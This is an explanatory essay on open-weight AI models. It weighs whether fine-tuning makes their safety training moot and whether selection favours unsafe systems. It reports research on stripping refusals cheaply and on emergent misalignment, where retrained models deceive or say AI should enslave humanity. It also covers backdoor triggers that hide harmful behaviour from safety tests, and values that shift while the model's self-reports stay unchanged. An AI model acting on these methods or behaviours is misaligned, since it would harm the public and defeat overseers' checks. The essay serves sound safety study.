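# Whether open model weights undermine AI safety research, and whether unsafe AI systems will outcompete safe ones

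## What the two claims say and the terms they use

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss. By contrast, people use ChatGPT and Claude through the companies that made them, and the models stay on servers those companies control.

Two arguments suggest that safety research can achieve less than its practitioners hope. The mootness claim is that safety techniques lose most of their value once anyone can modify the model. The selection argument is that unsafe systems will come to dominate the population of AI systems, because people copy systems for their economic output, whatever values the systems have.

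### Weights and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change the model's behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model answer helpfully and refuse to assist with crimes. These refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a person who has the weights can remove them with more fine-tuning.

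The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access to models, starting with those no outsider can use. Next come models that people use through an app, models that other software can call through a programming interface (an API), and models that customers can fine-tune through that interface while the company keeps the weights. Open-weight models follow, and then models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Only the last group is "open source" in the strict sense, though companies often use the phrase for open-weight models too.

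What a developer gives up by publishing weights is, first of all, sight of the model's use. A company that runs its own model can log requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware there is, as Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, puts it, no API, no logging and no telemetry. (A firm that rents out an open-weight model from its own data centre may still keep logs.)

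The developer also gives up the power to withdraw the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own machines. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b this way, and that model had over 3 million downloads a month at the time of the paper. Hosting sites can remove a model's files, which stops many casual users, but copies people have already downloaded keep working. A fix also reaches only those who choose to install it.

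People who run a model themselves can also modify it. Many companies place filters around a model to catch dangerous requests or answers, but anyone running the model themselves can leave these out. They can also retrain the model. Closed models can sometimes be modified too. Casper and colleagues note that several experiments on breaking safeguards by fine-tuning used a company's own fine-tuning service, but the company still holds the altered version and can delete it.

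### Guardrails, honesty and alignment

"Safety" covers several properties of a model, and the two arguments do not threaten them equally.

Guardrails are refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They work against at least some users, so someone who has the weights and wants help with a cyberattack has both the means and a motive to remove them. The mootness claim therefore applies most directly to guardrails. Their effect on a developer's earnings is less clear. A refusal may drive a customer to a competitor, but a bank may pay extra for a chatbot that will not embarrass it.

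Honesty training makes a model report what it takes to be true and not deceive the people it deals with. The motive to undo this training depends on whom the model would deceive. A shopkeeper who downloads a model to keep the accounts gains nothing by retraining it to give false totals. The shopkeeper might gain from a sales assistant that misleads customers, and a fraudster certainly would. Deliberate retraining is therefore less likely to remove honesty towards the person who runs the model than honesty towards everyone else. Market pressure can erode both, because buyers reward answers that look right and often cannot check them.

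Alignment is a system's pursuit of what people intend, but the term is of little use without specifying which people. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, with the operator's goals, from social alignment, with the goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. In its example of failed direct alignment, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid bias, but the program picks up on names and addresses instead and still produces biased decisions. In its example of failed social alignment, Mark builds a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network, as he intended, but also makes politics more polarised, and he keeps using it anyway.

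This distinction matters for both arguments. A person who retrains a model to obey them in everything has directly aligned it, but the retraining can destroy its alignment with everyone else. Businesses pay for systems that do what the operator wants, so competition should favour direct alignment wherever operators can tell whether they are getting it. Competition doesn't discourage harm to outsiders unless laws, lawsuits or loss of reputation make that harm costly to the operator. A system that pursues goals nobody gave it is aligned with neither its operator nor anyone else, and this is what people usually mean by losing control of AI.

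### The mootness claim in four steps

1. Whoever holds the weights can change how the model behaves. Casper and colleagues allow no exceptions: enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make the work more burdensome.

2. The change is cheap, and nobody can recall the model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes the expertise and cost as small. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, are more guarded. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, which for now leaves that work to well-resourced groups. But one such group is enough to produce a stripped version, and everyone else can then download it.

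3. Enough people will do it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

4. The harm depends on the modified copies and not on the original. However carefully a developer trained the first version, the dangerous user is running another one.

It follows from these steps that safety work on the original model achieves little. Scott Alexander writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post of August 2026, that open-weight AI is "outside centralized control, and so impossible to permanently align". He means this to cover both human misuse and AI turning against people, but is neutral on whether governments should ban open weights. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post of February 2026, makes the case at greater length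 against the defences proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It argues that training a model on written principles, screening its output and keeping bad actors away from it all depend on those actors not having the weights. It adds that one laboratory's success in controlling its own systems does nothing about powerful open models that other people run with few or no precautions.

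The third step is vague because "enough" depends on the harm. A single capable group with a model stripped of its safeguards may be enough to cause an engineered pandemic. Dishonest chatbots would fill ordinary commerce only if a large share of users switched to altered versions, and Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can also weaken safeguards, so some people will release less safe models without meaning to.

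People who accept the first three steps still disagree about the fourth. The damage a modified copy does depends partly on the defenses everyone else has. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in an exchange reproduced in the February post that open models would trail the best closed ones by about a year. Governments and companies with far stronger systems would then probably discover a terrorist group using an open model and shut it down. The post replies that this would mean monitoring most users of open models worldwide, which no country could do alone, and that closed models are not far enough ahead to make up for the lack of such surveillance. Alexander, who holds a milder form of Kokotajlo's view, thinks that if companies learn to align their closed models, a lead of roughly six months would give time to warn of a takeover by open ones and prepare against it.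 Alexander finds misuse by criminals more troubling.

The claim also applies to closed models, because anyone who stole their weights could do everything described above. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

### The selection argument in five steps

The second argument takes its form and two terms from evolutionary biology. A lineage is a model and the versions derived from it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses the word similarly, for the deployed instances of a model family or the successive versions of an AI agent's configuration. Fitness is the rate at which a kind of system is copied, deployed or used as the basis for new versions. Neither term implies that the software wants to spread.

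1. AI systems vary. Many developers build many systems, and their customers adapt them further, with different goals and different limits on what the system may do.

2. Their traits carry over into later systems. Sometimes this is literal copying of the weights. Developers also reuse training data, methods and designs, and imitate competitors' successful products.

3. Copying follows economic return. Firms deploy more of what earns money and build their next version on it. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats the strength of selection as a matter of degree: how far a model's performance decides whether developers use it for the next generation.

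4. Safety lowers the return. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) starts from this premise, describing alignment as a service to humans "at a cost in AI replication". A system that may break the law when it will not get caught has options that a law-abiding one lacks.

5. The unsafe share therefore grows, until unsafe systems dominate.

The computer scientist Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even if some developers succeed in building altruistic systems, "others will build less altruistic agents who will outcompete the altruistic ones".

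The last step is arithmetic. Suppose that in each generation, meaning each round of copying or each new version, unsafe systems multiply by a factor *u* and safe ones by a factor *s*. If the ratio of unsafe to safe systems is *r* at the start, then after *t* generations it is

*r* × (*u*/*s*)^*t*.

If one system in a hundred is unsafe at first, unsafe systems with a 5 per cent advantage per generation make up half the population after about 94 generations. With a 20 per cent advantage, they do so after about 25. A small advantage is therefore enough for them to become the majority, if it lasts. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, an economic treatment of the problem, Szentes (2024) states the principle that the fastest-propagating version comes to dominate the population.

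By the same formula, if safe systems earn more, *u*/*s* falls below one and the unsafe share shrinks. The first three steps establish only that some kind of selection takes place, and its direction depends on the fourth. The fourth step also depends most on the meaning of "safety", since alignment with a paying operator and consideration for strangers may have opposite effects on revenue. Unsafe systems would also have to keep their advantage, which a ban, a scandal or a new liability rule could reverse long before the ninety-fourth generation.

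### How the two arguments connect

Open weights support the selection argument in two ways. They make variation cheap, because anyone with modest means can modify an existing model instead of paying to train one from scratch. They also end the developer's control over copying. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that once people have downloaded the weights, they can modify, host and redistribute the model beyond the developer's sight or influence. A company can retire a bad version of a closed model, but with an open-weight model, thousands of people each decide which version to keep and pass on.

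The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He adopts a distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people decide which systems get copied, and ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. Publishing a model's weights does not by itself turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem one, because the thousands of people who download them still make choices, though they answer to no common authority and may want very different things.

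If unsafe systems do outcompete safe ones, that would also make the third step of the mootness claim, that enough people will modify the model, more plausible. If stripped versions earn more than intact ones, people with no malicious intent would have a financial reason to modify the model.

Yet neither argument relies on the other. Hendrycks's argument is based on competition among corporations and militaries, and it would hold even if every model in the world were closed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise assumes only that there are many developers, that their systems differ, and that competition determines which traits become common. The mootness claim can hold even without selection, because a stripped model could do great harm even if one group used it once, at a financial loss, and never copied it again.

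The two claims call for different remedies. Greater tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that survive more retraining, would weaken the mootness claim but would not affect competition between closed models. Making companies pay for the harm their systems do to outsiders would weaken the fourth step of the selection argument but would have little effect on a terrorist who has downloaded a model. Sources also disagree about whether the mootness claim extends to loss of control. Alexander and the February post say it does. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks particular to open weights because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

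## Llama 2 and after: how later training removes refusals and honesty

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023. Its largest version had 70 billion weights, and no open-weight model at the time was more capable. Meta put extensive work into making it safe. Testers tried to provoke harmful answers, and Meta used people's ratings to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Meta's paper described this work at length but did not address what would happen if someone downloaded the model and trained it further.

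Three months later, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported that retraining the largest version had cut its refusals of harmful requests from about 95 per cent to about 1 per cent, for less than $200. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that OpenAI's own fine-tuning service could be used to remove most of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than 20 cents. By July 2024, removing the safeguards of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 cost under $2.50, according to *Badllama 3* (2024).

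Qi and colleagues reached a conclusion close to the mootness claim. They wrote that investment in safeguards that act while a model is answering is "largely moot" unless there are also safeguards on fine-tuning. OpenAI can screen its customers' training data or add safety examples to it, but nobody can make a person with a downloaded model do either.

Removing safeguards by retraining would cost more for today's largest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which has almost ten times as many weights as Llama 2. But people can still do it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues). The report adds that developers have started to adopt defences designed to last, though nobody knows how well these work against real attackers. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of research priorities from more than 100 contributors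 in 13 countries, describes the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the earlier experiments and reaches the same conclusion.

### Harmless retraining

Qi and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safeguards. They trained models on popular public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, which a business might use to make a model more helpful. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share given the worst grade rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for a small Llama 2-Chat model and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing safety examples into the training data lowered the GPT-3.5 figure to about 20 per cent, still well above the original 5.5.

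A much larger experiment from November 2026 found that whether harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal depends on the data and partly on chance. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 new versions. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 versions. Training on general instructions usually weakened refusal. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on it, though maths problems did weaken it in one model. Repeating the same training with a different random starting point could change the share of harmful requests a model complied with by as much as 26 points. A firm that fine-tunes a model therefore cannot assume its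 safeguards are intact because they survived a similar project.

### Why refusals are shallow

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Safety training comes later and is far smaller. It teaches the model when to withhold that knowledge but leaves it in the weights. Casper and colleagues note that removing it is difficult, for developers as much as for anyone else.

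The Llama 2 experiment fits this account. The model retrained to remove refusals scored 63 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 62 per cent for the original. If refusals had been inseparable from the model's knowledge, removing them should have damaged its general abilities.

Cao and colleagues tested more directly whether a retrained model complies because it can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or whether it still can but no longer acts on the difference. They used probes, simple statistical classifiers that take as input the numbers inside a model while it processes a request. They fitted the probes to each original model and applied them, unchanged, to its retrained versions.

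At the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, they scored the harmful one higher at least 99.8 per cent of the time, even in a model that complied with more than nine in ten harmful requests. The probes did worse a few steps later, at the last point before the answer begins. There, in a typical model with weakened refusal, the probe missed 39 per cent of the harmful requests at its original cut-off. The gap between harmful and harmless requests at this point had shrunk more in models whose compliance had risen more (a correlation of −0.87).

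In one example, Llama 3.1 originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on ordinary instructions, it began its answer with a plan for the heist, although the probe still classified the request as harmful. When it was trained for the same amount on maths problems instead, it continued to refuse.

So retraining seems to weaken the link between detecting a harmful request and declining it. This evidence is limited, because a probe can show that a model contains information but not that the model uses it, and the largest model in the study had 32 billion weights. If this account is right, a company that accidentally weakened its model's refusals could restore them fairly easily, because the model would not have to relearn what is harmful, but it would be equally easy for someone to remove the refusals on purpose.

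### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that honesty may be no harder to remove than refusal concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes how it behaves on unrelated ones. One might expect honesty to be harder to remove because it affects everything a model says, whereas refusal is a single behaviour.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and does not mention them. According to a Nature Asia press summary, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Some of the retrained model's answers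 said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice. The researchers first reported this effect in February 2025.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in control experiments where the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It apparently mattered that the assistant in the examples was quietly harming the person it was supposed to help.

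The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose because the answers were interesting. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was only 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open-weight models, using 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete. One was about what the speaker would do after someone betrayed their trust. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

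GPT-4o again became misaligned, and its largest change was in deception, which rose by 23.1 percentage points. The effect was much less common among the open-weight models. Only two of the twelve showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The first two both had more than 200 billion weights, which is not reassuring, since the most capable open-weight models are also the largest.

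Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned the task well before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. In the other two it kept 75 and 87 per cent. Developers can therefore often prevent this kind of damage, but only if they look for it. Repairing it afterwards may be harder. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which corrective training did not carry over beyond chat-like settings.

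A single misalignment score is weak evidence of how honest a model is. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on thirteen sets of training data and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with similar overall scores could behave very differently. The paper also warns that a loss of ability can be counted as misalignment in the usual tests, and that the measured rates depend on the questions, the grader and the cut-offs.

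### Values learned early

If safety training is shallow because it comes late and is small, developers might do better to instil good values earlier. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one version, about 1 per cent of the training text was artificial documents, such as news stories, papers and fiction, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. The researchers gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one deceptive, power-seeking or otherwise misaligned. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of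 the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9 per cent of the time. On a second set of scenarios, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the figures were 40 and 6 per cent.

Much of this advantage survived when both models went through the same standard training to turn them into assistants. When they were then instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the other model 9 per cent. Training them on about 730 million more tokens (words or pieces of words) of programming and multiple-choice questions barely changed these rates. The second model's average scores on tests of general ability were 2 to 4 points lower than the ordinary model's.

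This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that values from pretraining are unusually durable. The ordinary model also kept the level of alignment it had reached by the end of its assistant training, so benign retraining did little damage to values from either source. The models were small, and picking one of two written options is very different from acting honestly over a long task.

By contrast, when Tice and colleagues trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all the models became broadly misaligned. The added documents gave no consistent protection.

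*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that very little contrary training can override values a model learned earlier. The study taught values to models of up to 110 billion weights during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final training. In the main experiment, a model assigns ships to trade routes in an invented world. It reads 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when a cheaper choice is available. It then trains on 8,192 practice decisions in which the charter and the cheapest option always agree. When the two later conflict, the model follows the charter 90 per cent of the time.

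The researchers then changed 164 of the practice decisions, or 2 per cent, so that they favoured profit over the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, however, it could still recall the rules and expressed a preference for them about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

The reverse also happened, though less strongly. Models that had learned to seek profit did so 92 per cent of the time, and training on a similar number of charter-following examples cut this to 46 per cent. Later training generally seems to weaken earlier values, whether they are good or bad. Baines and colleagues caution that their final training was much simpler than what leading companies use. The experiment also tested adherence to a charter for merchant ships, so its results may not apply to honesty.

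The two studies are compatible. Values from early training persisted through later training that was unrelated to them, but not through training that contradicted them. A hospital that fine-tunes an honest model on its filing system therefore has reason to expect it to stay honest, provided the training examples do not reward deception. But if a fraudster trains the same model to lie, its earlier training probably won't do much to prevent it.

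### Whether losing refusals means losing honesty

Retraining can therefore make a model dishonest. But the claim that open weights make safety research moot applies to honesty only if people retrain models this way, deliberately or by accident.

Most people who remove a model's refusals have no more reason to make it lie to them than a shopkeeper who uses it for accounts. Even a burglar who asks about an alarm system needs the right answer. This is an argument from incentives, since the experiments measured models and not the people who modify them. But if most people would be worse off with a dishonest model, the ease of removing guardrails is only weak evidence that honesty will disappear.

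The Llama 2 study has no measurements of truthfulness, but a few of its sample answers are suggestive. Asked how to manipulate a partner into staying, the stripped model produced a caveat that manipulation is often unethical, followed by instructions for doing it. Asked for a newspaper article claiming that smoking carries no real health risks, it produced one with an invented medical study, but added that smoking is dangerous. Readers of the article, unlike the person who requested it, would not know it was false.

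Training that removes a model's refusals also tends to remove its honesty towards outsiders. Retraining on harmless data weakens that honesty too. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, safeguards against fraud and deception were among those that weakened most consistently.

The incentive argument also assumes that users modify their own models, but they often download one that a stranger has modified. Qi and colleagues showed that the person who modifies a model can hide harmful behaviour in it. Their model gave harmful answers to only 4.2 per cent of harmful requests in an ordinary safety test, but to 63.3 per cent when the requests contained a secret phrase. Someone could presumably hide dishonesty in the same way, and a user who wanted an honest model would have trouble detecting it.

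Later training might also remove honesty by accident. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a defence ministry that retrains a model to refuse less and ends up with one that deceives its own staff. They did not test this case, and the control experiments give some reason to doubt that it would happen. Emergent misalignment appeared when a model learned to harm users secretly, but not when the flawed code had an open, educational purpose. Training a model to comply with harmful requests looks more like the second case, since the user gets what they asked for. The February 2025 version of the emergent misalignment paper also reported that models trained on insecure code behaved differently from models that accepted harmful requests.

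That reply doesn't cover every route. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in how a task was scored, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. Training models to be friendly is a more ordinary example. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that it also makes them more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell people what they want to hear. A company might train for friendliness to please its customers, without intending to mislead them.

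The likelier danger to honesty towards the user is therefore that an operator who wants an honest model will fail to notice that retraining has made it less honest. Counting refusals will not reveal this, and if the ship experiment is a guide, neither will asking the model about its principles. The operator has to check the model's statements and actions against the facts, before and after retraining, on tasks that create an incentive to answer falsely.

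## Deep Ignorance, gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro: releasing models that will be modified

Developers who publish a model's weights can expect some users to try to train away its safety training, usually with success. But developers still decide what the model learns before release, and they can find out how dangerous it would be if someone modified it to cause harm. A 2025 project called Deep Ignorance tried to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. OpenAI built a harmful version of its open-weight model gpt-oss to see how much damage it could do. The Chinese company Moonshot AI cut hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable models anyone can now download.

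### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing, which should be easier than teaching it material it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harder the teaching is. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

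The filter has two stages. First, a program checks every document against a list of technical terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. About 92 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small text classifier then checks the rest and rejects those it rates as dangerous. The researchers trained it partly on examples that experts had labelled. This second stage can keep a school textbook that happens to mention pathogens in the training data. Running the classifier took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model.

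In the experiments, the researchers mostly used a blunter version of the filter. They dropped every document the word list caught, about 8 per cent, from the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, they filtered one model's data with the word list alone, which removed 9 per cent of documents, and another's with the word list and the classifier, which removed 5 per cent.

The researchers tested the models with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can beat chance on these without knowing the biology, because the longest of the four answers is correct 46 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model rates each answer separately. On the harder test, the models trained on filtered data did no better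 than chance. Filtering did not noticeably harm their general knowledge or reasoning.

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on two passes through the 24,453 dangerous documents. This took 17 hours on two high-end chips and about 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after the model had processed a batch of text. Across this and other attacks, the filtered models resisted better than models with rival defences in all but one comparison. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid the main rival defence, restored none of the missing knowledge. So a company that retrains a filtered model for its own business is unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident, though it might accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

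The main weakness is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's model Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Someone could get the same effect by giving the model a search engine or a folder of papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a paper can also read it, so the model adds little. That reply is fair for a small model that looks up single facts, but weaker for a model that can read hundreds of papers and work out a plan from them, which few people could do unaided.

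An additional defence called circuit breaking helped with this problem. It trains a model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal processing but ordinary ones don't, and models trained this way often failed to use the abstract. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone able to run a hundred steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to get. The question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. They did not test how much of this material an attacker would need.

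The models were also small and fairly weak, and the researchers never turned them into chat assistants. The result is good evidence that a model can remain ignorant of a narrow subject despite a determined attempt to teach it, but it does not show that a much larger model would, since that model could infer more from the biology it was trained on.

### Building the harmful version first

OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025, but it relied on a different kind of evidence when deciding to release the model. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the version people download, not the version an attacker would make from it. So the OpenAI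 team made the attacker's version itself, using a procedure it calls malicious fine-tuning.

The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests reduced its refusals to nearly zero and left its abilities intact.

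The team then trained the model to be better at causing harm. For biology, they trained it to research questions with a web browser, using public datasets and some of OpenAI's own. Early versions lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, the model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

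According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the tests were meant to determine whether an attacker could raise the larger model to the level OpenAI calls "High", and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team compared the harmful version with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

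The harmful version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training made little difference to its hacking ability. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated company network without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

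One test shows why refusal rates were the wrong thing to measure. Its written questions cover the stages of making a biological weapon, and experts score about 20 per cent. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the harmful version outscored the experts. Researchers use the term "safety gap" for the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. When the gap is large, the released model looks much safer than the one an attacker would use.

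This was a far more demanding test than counting refusals, but it could have overstated or understated the risk. The team did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. On the other hand, its training sets were small and its software tools simple, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model, for example by training it on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. The weights also stay available while fine-tuning methods improve, so a worst case measured in 2025 may understate what an attacker could do two years later.

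The study also complicates the findings of Deep Ignorance. When training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. A likely explanation is that halving a dataset still leaves many of its facts in the remaining half or elsewhere in the training data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document for Deep Ignorance. If that explanation is right, partial filtering could achieve very little.

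### "No worse than existing models"

One objection to OpenAI's second question is that its standard shifts with each more capable release. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher on a weapons test than the best one before it. Every developer could truthfully say its release added little, yet after ten releases the best open model would score 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as the risk a release adds.

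OpenAI's first question partly addresses the objection, because the High threshold does not move when a competitor releases a model. But a fixed threshold protects people only if the developer keeps to it when its competitors do not. If another company has already released a model above the threshold, withholding one more does much less good, and the developer still loses customers. Comparing a new model with existing ones is therefore reasonable for one company deciding on one release, but it fails as a rule for the whole industry because no developer who follows it is responsible for the combined effect of all the releases.

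Wallace and colleagues also expected that, at the pace of progress in 2025, even small open models might eventually reach High. They called for new ways to stop users training models for certain tasks, and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks.

### Filtering while general ability rises

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how quickly the standard can change. Moonshot announced it in October 2026 and, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), had published the weights by early November. Moonshot's launch post describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning, covering hundreds of kinds of work.

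During this training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot attributes the skill partly to security-related text in the midtraining data and partly to security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For the open release, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming material.

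Moonshot then measured the effect, which developers rarely do in public. The test gives the model a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, along with its source code and a short hint. The model has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. A version trained on the full data succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the earlier K3 managed 33.3 per cent.

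The cuts removed 9.5 of the roughly 57 points the model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. They doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which might matter to an attacker who gets only one chance. But someone who downloads the model can practise on a copy of the target software as often as they like.

The OpenAI study may help explain why so much of the ability survived. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Programmers want a model without these general weaknesses, so a developer who fixes them for paying customers also makes the model better at hacking, and removing text about cyberattacks does not prevent this.

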